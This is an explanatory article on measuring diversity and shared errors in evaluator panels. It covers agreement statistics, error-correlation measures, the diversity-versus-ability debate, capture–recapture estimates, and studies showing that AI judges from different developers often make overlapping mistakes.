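Suppose three evaluators give an output 8, 8 and 9 out of ten. If its true quality is 8, their errors are 0, 0 and 1. If its true quality is 5, their errors are 3, 3 and 4. The scores are the same in both cases. This is also true for a set of outputs. If we add any amount to an output's true quality and subtract the same amount from every evaluator's error on it, the scores don't change, and neither does any statistic calculated from them, including measures of disagreement. Finding an error that all the evaluators share therefore requires external evidence of true quality, or an assumption that cannot be tested with the scores alone.

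To see what disagreement does measure, split each evaluator's error into a shared part, which is the same for everyone, and an individual part. Call their variances C and U, and suppose that the parts are independent. The total variance s² is C + U, and the correlation r is C / (C + U), so the floor s²r is simply C. For a panel of k evaluators:

- variance of the average error = C + U/k
- expected disagreement = U(k − 1)/k

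Disagreement here means the average squared distance between the members' scores and the panel's mean. The shared variance C appears only in the first formula, so disagreement contains no information about it. Consider two panels of five:

| | Shared variance C | Individual variance U | Variance of average error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonious panel | 4 | 1 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
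| Quarrelsome panel | 0.25 | 4 | 1.05 | 3.2 |

One panel's members disagree four times as much as the other's, but the variance of that panel's average error is only a quarter as large, so a team that chose the panel with higher agreement would select the worse panel.

Disagreement does not necessarily mean that something has gone wrong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent advisers split with at least two votes on each side. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but the panel splits in this way on 61% of questions. Sasahara and colleagues also suggest that unusually little disagreement could be evidence of dependence, after allowing for easy questions and differences in accuracy. That allowance requires some idea of the advisers'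 accuracy, which their votes alone may not provide.

These limits apply when evaluators give only scores or votes. If an evaluator also writes "received 5 April" beside the stamp 04/05, the office can check that reading of the date against the handbook.

### When the anchor is wrong too

An external anchor solves the problem only if its errors are understood. If the reference label for an output is two points too low, every evaluator who scored that output accurately will seem two points too generous, and the panel will appear to share an error that is actually in the label. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in an anchor always has this effect and does not change how much the evaluators disagree with each other.

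*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had three AI judges compare pairs of answers and checked their choices against human votes. All three differed from the human vote on 15.8% of 2,351 comparisons, against 3.5% expected if their disagreements with the vote had been independent. The excess may reflect errors the judges share, but it may also reflect unusual votes, because each vote came from a single user. If that user preferred an answer most people would consider worse, three competent judges would all differ from the vote. When the study pooled the votes to decide which of two AI systems was better, the judges shared only one wrong conclusion across 23 pairs of systems. This suggests that unusual votes explain much of the excess, although the data are not enough to determine how much.

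One remedy is to use two anchors. If their errors are unrelated to each other and to the evaluators' errors, any pattern that appears against both anchors comes from the evaluators. Afrin and Shihab consider this most credible when the anchors work differently, such as an exact automatic check and an AI judge from outside the panel.

The more serious danger for detecting misreadings is that the anchor shares the evaluators' mistake. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) offers a way to measure this shared error using at least two judges and two anchors. The method assumes that a single common factor accounts for everything the judges' errors share, which the data cannot fully test. When Sunkavalli ran a preliminary check of the method's assumptions on two real panels, one of human raters and one of AI judges, both panels failed.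 Even where the assumptions hold, the method counts a bias as true quality if it affects every judge and anchor equally. It is also unsuitable for judges that share a prompt template, because the template may have given them all the same error.

If American experts wrote the grant office's reference labels, using the handbook as a second anchor would expose the misreading, but adding more American experts would not. Another approach is to reword the instruction and see whether the verdicts change. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that answering any question about an AI judge itself, rather than the outputs it scores, requires either gold labels or varied phrasings.

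### Different but less accurate

Adding an evaluator with a different perspective can make a panel less accurate if that evaluator is wrong more often than the others. Suppose one evaluator is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, all independently. A majority vote of the three is right 89% of the time, which is less often than the first evaluator alone. Kohli observed something similar on one of the datasets in the study, where the best AI judge was right on 84% of items and the panel of nine on 78%.

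Adding a less accurate evaluator can also make an average worse. If one evaluator's error has a variance of 1, another's has a variance of v, and the errors are independent, the variance of their average is (1 + v)/4. The average is therefore less precise than the first evaluator alone whenever v is greater than 3. Giving the less accurate evaluator a smaller weight would avoid this, but it requires knowing which evaluator is less accurate. If accuracy is measured against reference labels that contain a widespread misreading, the evaluators who noticed the misreading would receive the lowest weights.

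Under an any-flag rule, by contrast, adding an evaluator cannot reduce the chance that at least one evaluator flags a misreading, as long as the others judge as they did before. But an inaccurate evaluator raises the number of false alarms, so adding one is worthwhile only if the extra misreadings found justify the extra reviews.

### Does diversity beat ability?

The best-known argument for accepting less able members in return for diversity is Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They summarised their result as "diversity trumps ability".

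Hong and Page's problem solvers are search programs on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Every program has three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It looks that many points ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its three steps leads to one. In a group, each program starts where the previous one stopped, and the search ends when no member can find an improvement. Over 50 trials with step lengths of up to 12, groups of the ten best programs reached an average value of 92.56, while groups of ten random programs reached 94.53. Hong and Page explain that the best programs resemble each other and so get stuck in the same places.

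They also proved that, for some group sizes, a randomly drawn group outperforms a group of the best individuals. The theorem assumes that no problem solver always finds the best solution, that wherever one gets stuck another can make progress, and that there is a single best performer.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected to both parts. She points out that the theorem is false as stated, because it needs a further assumption that no two solutions have the same value. Once corrected, it is almost trivial. Imagine six problem solvers, one for each face of a die. The best 50 from 10,000 throws will very probably be 50 copies of the same best solver, and in this model 50 copies do no better than one. A group chosen by just 50 throws does better because it will very probably include all six solvers, who by assumption always succeed together.

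Thompson also reran the simulation and attributed the random groups' success to randomness, which often improves algorithms. Groups chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the median of 200 random groups, though they should have done best if diversity were responsible.

This last test is weaker than it looks because Hong and Page's measure compares the steps position by position. It treats the programs (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, even though both check the same three distances and therefore get stuck at exactly the same points. A group can score the maximum on this measure and still contain such programs. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends diversity as the explanation and concludes that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure it. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* rejects most of Thompson's criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant,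 but describes the discussion of randomisation as valuable.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) responds to Page's reply to Thompson and changes the assumptions to obtain a theorem in which ability trumps diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. One reason for caution is that the programs in Hong and Page's simulation differed very little in ability. In the run they describe in detail, the best program scored 87.3 on its own and the worst 84.3, so choosing programs at random gave up almost no individual ability.

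For evaluators, the most important assumption in Hong and Page's model is that all the programs assign the same value to each point, so when one reaches a better point, the next starts from there. Evaluators who share a misreading don't judge by the same standard as a member who reads the instruction correctly, so the correct verdict looks like a mistake to them. The panel can benefit from that member only if the others can't dismiss the objection by outvoting it.

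## How is the diversity of an evaluator pool measured?

Some measures of diversity describe who the evaluators are, for example how many nationalities, first languages or AI developers a pool includes. Others compare how the evaluators judge the same items. A pool can be much more diverse by one kind of measure than by the other.

One simple measure of a pool's diversity is the chance that two randomly chosen members belong to different groups. The nine AI judges that Kohli studied came from seven developers, and 34 of the 36 possible pairs combined judges from different developers, a score of 94%. But their errors overlapped so much that the effective number of evaluators was only 2.2.

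A team needs only a list of members to count groups, so it can do this before anyone has judged anything. The count is informative only if the groups differ in how they read the instruction. Nationality, for example, matters for the grant office's date stamps but was no help with the water tank that Berry and his colleagues discussed, where the missing person was somebody who knew about the waves.

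### Why agreement is a poor guide

The most common statistics on how evaluators judge are measures of agreement. Cohen's kappa compares how often two evaluators agree with how often they would agree by chance, if each gave every verdict as often as before but at random:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for chance and works with any number of evaluators.

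The correction for chance agreement can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 AI judges on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. The best judge had a raw agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.51.

Kappa can also be low when evaluators rarely differ. Suppose two evaluators each flag five of 100 outputs, and two of the outputs they flag are the same. They agree on 94 outputs, but chance would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.37. This often happens in safety evaluations, where most outputs can receive the same verdict, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports raw agreement. Kappa also assumes that the same two evaluators judge every item. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that almost no evaluation of AI agents meets this assumption,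 because the judges usually rotate.

Even a well-chosen agreement statistic doesn't measure useful diversity. Evaluators who judge by coin toss have a kappa near zero, but they catch misreadings only by luck. Evaluators who all misread day-first date stamps as month-first have a kappa of 1, as they would if they all read them correctly.

Kohli's panel shows both problems. The judges' errors overlapped heavily, even though the panel's alpha was between 0.55 and 0.58 on three datasets. That is only moderate agreement by the usual standards and might suggest a healthy range of opinion. On one of these datasets, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong.

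### Measuring shared errors

Comparing evaluators' mistakes is more useful. The table shows hypothetical verdicts by four evaluators on ten applications, where T means on time, L late and X exempt from the deadline. Each evaluator has three wrong verdicts, shown in bold.

| Application | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | L | L | L | T | T | T | X | X | L | T |
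| A | **T** | **T** | **T** | T | T | T | X | X | L | T |
| B | **T** | **T** | L | **L** | T | T | X | X | L | T |
| C | **X** | **X** | L | T | **L** | T | X | X | L | T |
| D | L | L | **T** | T | T | **L** | **T** | X | L | T |

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two evaluators' error records, with 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. If the evaluators are wrong on shares p₁ and p₂ of the items, and both are wrong on a share p₁₂, then:

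φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

A and B are both wrong on two of the ten applications, so φ = (0.2 − 0.09) / 0.21 = 0.52. This correlation is used to calculate the effective number of evaluators. Kohli chose phi over kappa because kappa mixes how common errors are with how much they coincide.

Phi does not depend on which wrong verdict an evaluator gave. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, random guessing among the wrong options would produce 33% agreement, but the average pair of models agreed 60% of the time. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 13% and 42%.

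Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both kinds of information in a measure they call CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It has the same form as kappa, but it calculates chance agreement from the evaluators' accuracy. If two evaluators are right with probabilities a₁ and a₂, and each item has m possible verdicts, then:

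chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both pick the same wrong verdict, assuming they choose among the wrong verdicts at random. For A and B, the terms add up to 0.49 + 0.045 = 0.535. They actually agree on 80% of applications, so CAPA is (0.8 − 0.535) / (1 − 0.535) = 0.57.

| | A and B | A and C | A and D |
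|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Phi | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| CAPA | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Applications with the same wrong verdict | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Phi is the same for the first two pairs, although A and C give different wrong verdicts on applications 1 and 2, which would prompt someone to investigate. Agreement when both are wrong differs between those pairs, but it is the same for A and D as for A and B because it doesn't account for how rarely A and D are wrong together. CAPA is the same for the last two pairs, although A and D share an error that nobody would notice and A and C don't. The plain count in the last row is the most direct measure for detecting misreadings.

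CAPA can also use the probabilities that a model assigns to each option. This lets it take into account that two models that put 51% and 49% on the first of two options are almost identical, even though their verdicts differ. When evaluators give only pass or fail verdicts, two wrong verdicts on the same item are always the same. CAPA then equals phi if the evaluators are equally accurate.

All these measures of error overlap need reference labels, and a mistake in those labels can look like an error that the evaluators share. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) makes the more limited point that where the true label is uncertain, some of the apparent model error is annotation error.

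A high overlap in evaluators' errors does not show what caused it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found correlated errors across two kinds of AI judge. Every judge might have read the rubric too literally, or the human raters might have followed unwritten conventions, but the data could not distinguish between these and several other explanations.

### Similar models as judges

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked models' answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after they controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model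 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

These results suggest that the common precaution of stopping a model from judging its own answers is not enough, because a different model with similar weaknesses may accept the same mistakes. They don't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Proving this would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

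Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. In a separate experiment, strong models learned more from a weaker model's labels when the two models' errors overlapped less. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the similarity scores come from multiple-choice tests, so the findings may not apply to newer judges reading long instructions.

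### False agreement and pairs of opposite claims

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study false agreement, which they define as two models accepting the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, rearranging the formula for phi gives:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

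The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.3. They will both accept the same false claim 4% + 4.8% = 8.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 lowers this rate to 7.2%. Reducing both error rates to 15% while leaving the correlation at 0.3 lowers it to 6.1%, so a more accurate pair can produce less false agreement than a more diverse one.

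The formula needs reference labels that show which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without these labels. They give both models two opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one claim is true, so if both models accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim. The rate of false agreement is 10%, but the test shows only that it is at least 6%. In the other four pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. When both models flip, their answers look exactly like agreement on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no higher minimum is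 possible from the verdicts alone, because swapping which claim is true would leave the verdicts unchanged.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using claims from five datasets. They recorded each model's written answers and trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. On the four datasets with suitable opposite claims, the test certified 71% to 98% of false agreement between written answers, depending on the dataset. This was partly because the models tended to answer yes to everything. Correcting for that lowered the range to 30% to 78%. For the probes, the range was 5% to 77%.

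Systematic misreadings are the errors this test is least likely to detect, because it detects evaluators who contradict themselves. A person or model that carefully but mistakenly reads 04/05 as 5 April will reject the claim that the application is late and accept the claim that it is on time. Both answers are wrong, but they are consistent with each other.

Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether pairing models from different families reduces shared errors. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

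The formula helps to explain this. Two of the five families contained only one model each, and these two models made the cross-family pairs look worse because they were less accurate than average. With them excluded, and with the first type of probe, the correlation term fell from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims and the independent term rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. Overall, false agreement fell by about one percentage point, whereas it ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs. Choosing a pair by measuring its shared errors should therefore work much better than choosing it by family.

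Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both models' probes accepted by how close the less confident probe was to changing its verdict. Of the most doubtful 10%, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all accepted claims. The ranking helps a reviewer decide which claims to check first when checks are limited, but it would miss a misreading shared by both models with high confidence. The study used short, fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing.

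### Differences between groups of people

Human evaluators often judge matters such as safety or offensiveness, which may have no reference label. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) measures whether members of a group judge alike and whether they judge differently from everyone else. Its group association index divides agreement within the group, usually calculated with Krippendorff's alpha, by agreement between members and outsiders, calculated with a similar statistic. A value above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders.

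The ratio needs both parts because high agreement within a group could mean that everyone finds the task easy, and low agreement with outsiders could mean that everyone finds it hard. To check whether a value could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the raters' demographic details while leaving their ratings unchanged, and count how often the shuffled groups produce a value at least as extreme.

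They applied this to 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. All 104 raters, who lived in the United States, judged every conversation. Neither age nor gender had a significant effect on its own, but some combinations of race and gender did.

| Group | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
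| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
| Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

White men agreed with each other partly because they preferred "safe" to "unsafe" by almost three to one. Asian women agreed with outsiders more than with each other, so they shouldn't be treated as a group with a shared view. Some of the groups were small (nine White men and nine Asian women), and only the ratio for White men remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The categories that matter also depend on the task. Prabhakaran and colleagues found significant differences by age as well in ratings of offensive social media posts from 21 countries.

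GRASP requires demographic details for the raters and several raters from each group judging the same items. Its main limitation here is that a high ratio does not show why a group differs. British and American evaluators would form two distinct groups when judging the date stamps, because one group misreads them, and might also do so when judging a joke, because they find different things funny. If both groups shared a misreading, the ratio would not reveal it. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate valuable from undesirable disagreement.

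### Planting misreadings on purpose

A more direct test is to plant misreadings and count how many the pool finds. The grant office could take a correct list of verdicts, replace the 40 affected ones with the ones a month-first reader would give, and see whether anyone in the pool objects. The pool's recall is the share of planted misreadings it finds.

Recall by itself can be badly misleading, because evaluators also object to sound work. If one evaluator's objection is enough to flag an item, a large panel could flag most of the planted misreadings through false alarms alone.

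In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), an AI judge had to find faults in the work of AI agents but saw only the user's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge could not have detected them, yet it flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the type. Mohammadi corrects for this by including an unaltered twin of each faulty item and subtracting the share of twins flagged from the share of faulty items flagged. The difference is zero for these four types.

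*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses the same subtraction and separately counts the missed errors that could cause the most harm. The separate count matters because a pool with good average recall might still miss the most serious misreadings.

The kind of fault also matters. *EngTrace* (2025) planted 120 defects in solutions to engineering problems. Half were single-digit errors, and the others misstated a criterion, rule or formula without changing any numbers, which is closer to a misreading. A judge got credit only if it flagged the altered step and not the original. None of the four AI judges labelled more than about a third of the misstatements as errors.

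A team can plant only the misreadings it thinks of. If the people who design the test also read the stamps month-first, they won't plant that error, and the pool may score 100% even though its evaluators make the same error. Collecting misreadings from past failures, or asking outsiders to invent them, would make the test less dependent on the team's assumptions.

### Estimating how many remain

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate how many misreadings nobody has found. Ecologists use it to count animals, and it was introduced to software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

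Suppose one evaluator finds 12 different misreadings, another finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second evaluator found half of the first one's misreadings, and so may have found half of all of them. That suggests a total of 20:

estimated total = n₁n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of misreadings each evaluator found, and m is the number both found. Together they found 16, so about four remain. A common variant for small samples, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, gives an estimated total of 19.4. The logic is similar with more evaluators. If most of the misreadings were each found by only one evaluator, many others probably remain.

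The calculation assumes that the evaluators find misreadings independently and that all misreadings are equally hard to find. Suppose there are 30 misreadings, but no one in the pool can detect ten of them. The two evaluators could produce lists of 12 and 10 with six in common, and the estimate would still be 20. Misreadings that every evaluator misses therefore make the estimate too low.

Evaluators with very different strengths cause the opposite error. If their lists of 12 and 10 misreadings had only one in common, the estimate would be 120, even if the 21 they found were the only ones. A pool chosen for its variety could therefore appear to miss far more misreadings than it does.

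Capture-recapture estimates tend to be too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) attributes this to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

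False alarms also distort the estimate. Suppose one list contains all 20 real misreadings and the other contains 15 items, only ten of them real. The estimate is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, which is 50% too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that this follows from the formula. Someone therefore has to confirm that each reported misreading is real and decide whether two evaluators have described the same one.

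### Using anchors to measure shared error

When evaluators give numerical scores, Sunkavalli's method is another way to measure the errors they share. It uses the covariances between the scores of at least two judges and two anchors, and does not assume that either anchor is free of error.

Let q be the variance of the outputs' true quality and C the variance of the error that the judges share. Let b₁ and b₂ be the covariances between this shared error and the errors of the two anchors, so that a clean anchor has a value of zero. Under Sunkavalli's assumptions, the scores have these covariances:

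- between two judges: K = q + C
- between the judges and each anchor: M₁ = q + b₁ and M₂ = q + b₂
- between the two anchors: P = q + b₁b₂/C

The team can calculate K, M₁, M₂ and P from the scores, and then solve for the unknown quality variance:

q = (KP − M₁M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

Suppose K is 1.8, M₁ is 1, M₂ is 1.4 and P is 1. Then q is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, C is 0.8, b₁ is 0 and b₂ is 0.4, so the first anchor is clean and the second shares some of the judges' error. If the team had only the second anchor and assumed it was clean, it would take q to be 1.4 and C to be 0.4, missing half of the judges' shared error.

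The formula fails when either anchor contains all of the judges' shared error, because the denominator is then zero. Labels from American experts could come close to this if the evaluators are also American. The method also fails when all the judges and anchors use a scale with a few fixed grades, such as 1 to 5, no matter how many anchors there are. This rules out many ordinary evaluations, including those with only pass or fail verdicts.

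Sunkavalli's method can give badly wrong estimates for a panel that fails its preliminary check. Sunkavalli applied the method anyway to the panel of six AI judges that had failed, using three artificial anchors whose errors had correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7 with the judges' shared error. The estimates were 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, so the clean anchor looked heavily contaminated, and the third estimate was above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

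## Do AI judges from different developers make different mistakes?

Teams that want a varied panel of AI judges usually pick models from different developers. The argument for this dates from 2024, when many evaluations relied on a single large judge, typically OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed using three smaller models instead: Command R from Cohere, where they worked, Haiku from Anthropic, and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI.

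The main test used models' answers to general-knowledge questions. Each question came with a reference answer, and the judges decided whether the model's answer contained it. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge's verdicts and those of human annotators on three datasets.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
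| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of the three smaller models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did on all three datasets, and it cost seven to eight times less. Its ranking of chatbots was also closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on chatbots. On another dataset, models' scores were most inflated when they judged themselves, and pooling the verdicts reduced this bias.

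However, most of the panel's advantage came from replacing GPT-4, since the best of the three smaller judges did almost as well alone. The panel's kappa was 0.014 and 0.004 higher than that judge's on two datasets and 0.006 lower on the third.

GPT-4 seems to have misread the task. The judges only had to compare an answer with the reference, but Verga and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 used background knowledge to judge whether the answer was true. When they told it not to overthink or worry about wider factuality, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The same instructions hardly affected Haiku and made GPT-3.5 much worse. Models from different developers evidently interpreted this prompt differently, and a panel of three GPT-4 judges would probably have repeated the mistake.

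Verga and colleagues also found a real example of a problem like the grant office's date stamps. A simple program that searched each output for the exact reference answer unfairly marked down Cohere's models because they tended to write dates in the Canadian or British format, while the reference answers mostly used the American one.

### Which models share errors?

Kim and colleagues tested the assumption behind mixed panels on a much larger scale. They analysed the answers of 349 models to one set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to another set of 14,042. They then estimated which features of a pair went with a higher rate of giving the same wrong answer when both models were wrong. (The last row of the table combines three terms from their statistical model.)

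| Feature of the pair | Set with 349 models | Set with 71 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

In the second set, how much the models' mistakes overlapped depended much more on their accuracy than on whether they shared a developer. A team that takes the strongest model from each developer may therefore get less variety than it expects. But errors in the answer key could explain part of this pattern, because the accurate models would all be marked wrong on the same questions.

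Models with different brand names may still share an origin. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Shared errors also distort scores when one model's answers serve as the answer key for other models. Kim and colleagues found that the model used as the judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks the mistakes they share as correct, and underrates more accurate models, because it marks their correct answers wrong on questions it gets wrong itself.

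Models from different developers also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but it comes from other research, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Some overlap is unavoidable for both models and people, because when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong at once.

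### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli measured the overlap among AI judges directly in the May 2026 study that produced the 0.39 correlation cited earlier. The nine judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). On a third, AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations for a pair of observations.

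Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset. Every item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label served as the reference. A fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot replies.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of evaluators | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
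| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Panel accuracy if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The last row comes from a simulation. Kohli recorded how often each judge confuses one label with another, then drew the nine votes independently at those rates and took the majority. The real panel did much worse than the simulated one on every dataset. It matched the best single judge on MNLI and did worse than the best judge on the other three.

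On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one item. They gave the same wrong label on 29 of the 51, so 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong. On the other 22, they split between the two wrong labels, so a reviewer would at least have seen a disagreement.

The panel labeled 26 of the 51 items "contradiction", although this was the correct label for only 16.5% of the full sample. Either an overly broad reading of the word or poor reasoning about the sentences would produce this pattern, and Kohli did not try to separate the two.

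Mixing developers made little difference. Judges from the same developer had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different developers. Errors were most correlated between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, and least correlated between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, at 0.16. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven developers, the effective number of judges was 1.93, slightly below the average of 2.09 for all possible groups of seven.

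Kohli also checked whether the prompt or settings caused the overlap. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the models' outputs more random all left the effective number on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.17. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, but the best of the stable methods closed only 11% of the gap between the real and the simulated panel.

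Under Eckhardt and Lee's theory, the overlap would come from items that are hard for every judge. Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI to shared difficulty, or 13.5% with a finer measure, but both figures use human disagreement about an item as the measure of its difficulty. Items that are easy for people can still be hard for language models, so the figures show that human disagreement is a poor predictor of where the models fail, but they do not refute the theory.

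Human annotators' errors seem to overlap less. Kohli estimates an effective number of between 4.0 and 5.8 for ten human labels per item, which implies error correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The estimate assumes that annotators are interchangeable, since Kohli drew ten labels at random from each item's 100 without tracking individuals across items. It therefore describes a panel newly drawn from the whole crowd for each item, and the errors of ten people with the same background could overlap much more. The comparison also favours people because the same crowd supplied the reference labels.

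### What if the majority is wrong?

The majority label used for these figures may itself be mistaken or contested. Of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got "wrong", 36 were in the third of the sample where people disagreed most. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the same label as the panel. Many of these items may be ambiguous, and the judges may have taken a defensible minority view.

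However, disputed labels can't explain all of the overlap. Kohli repeated the calculation on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and the effective number rose only to 2.67.

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used a different method, which doesn't require a single correct label. They gave items from the same three datasets to 32 models from ten developers, including newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and asked how many randomly drawn human labels would match the full spread of human opinion as closely as the 32 judges did.

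Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels. If we draw m labels at random, the expected squared distance between their proportions and the true ones is:

(1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²) / m = 0.54 / m

Three human labels would have an expected squared distance of 0.18, so a panel with that distance is equivalent to three people. By this measure, the 32 judges were equivalent to 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.75 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Li and colleagues estimate that none of these figures would exceed 4.0, however many similar judges were added.

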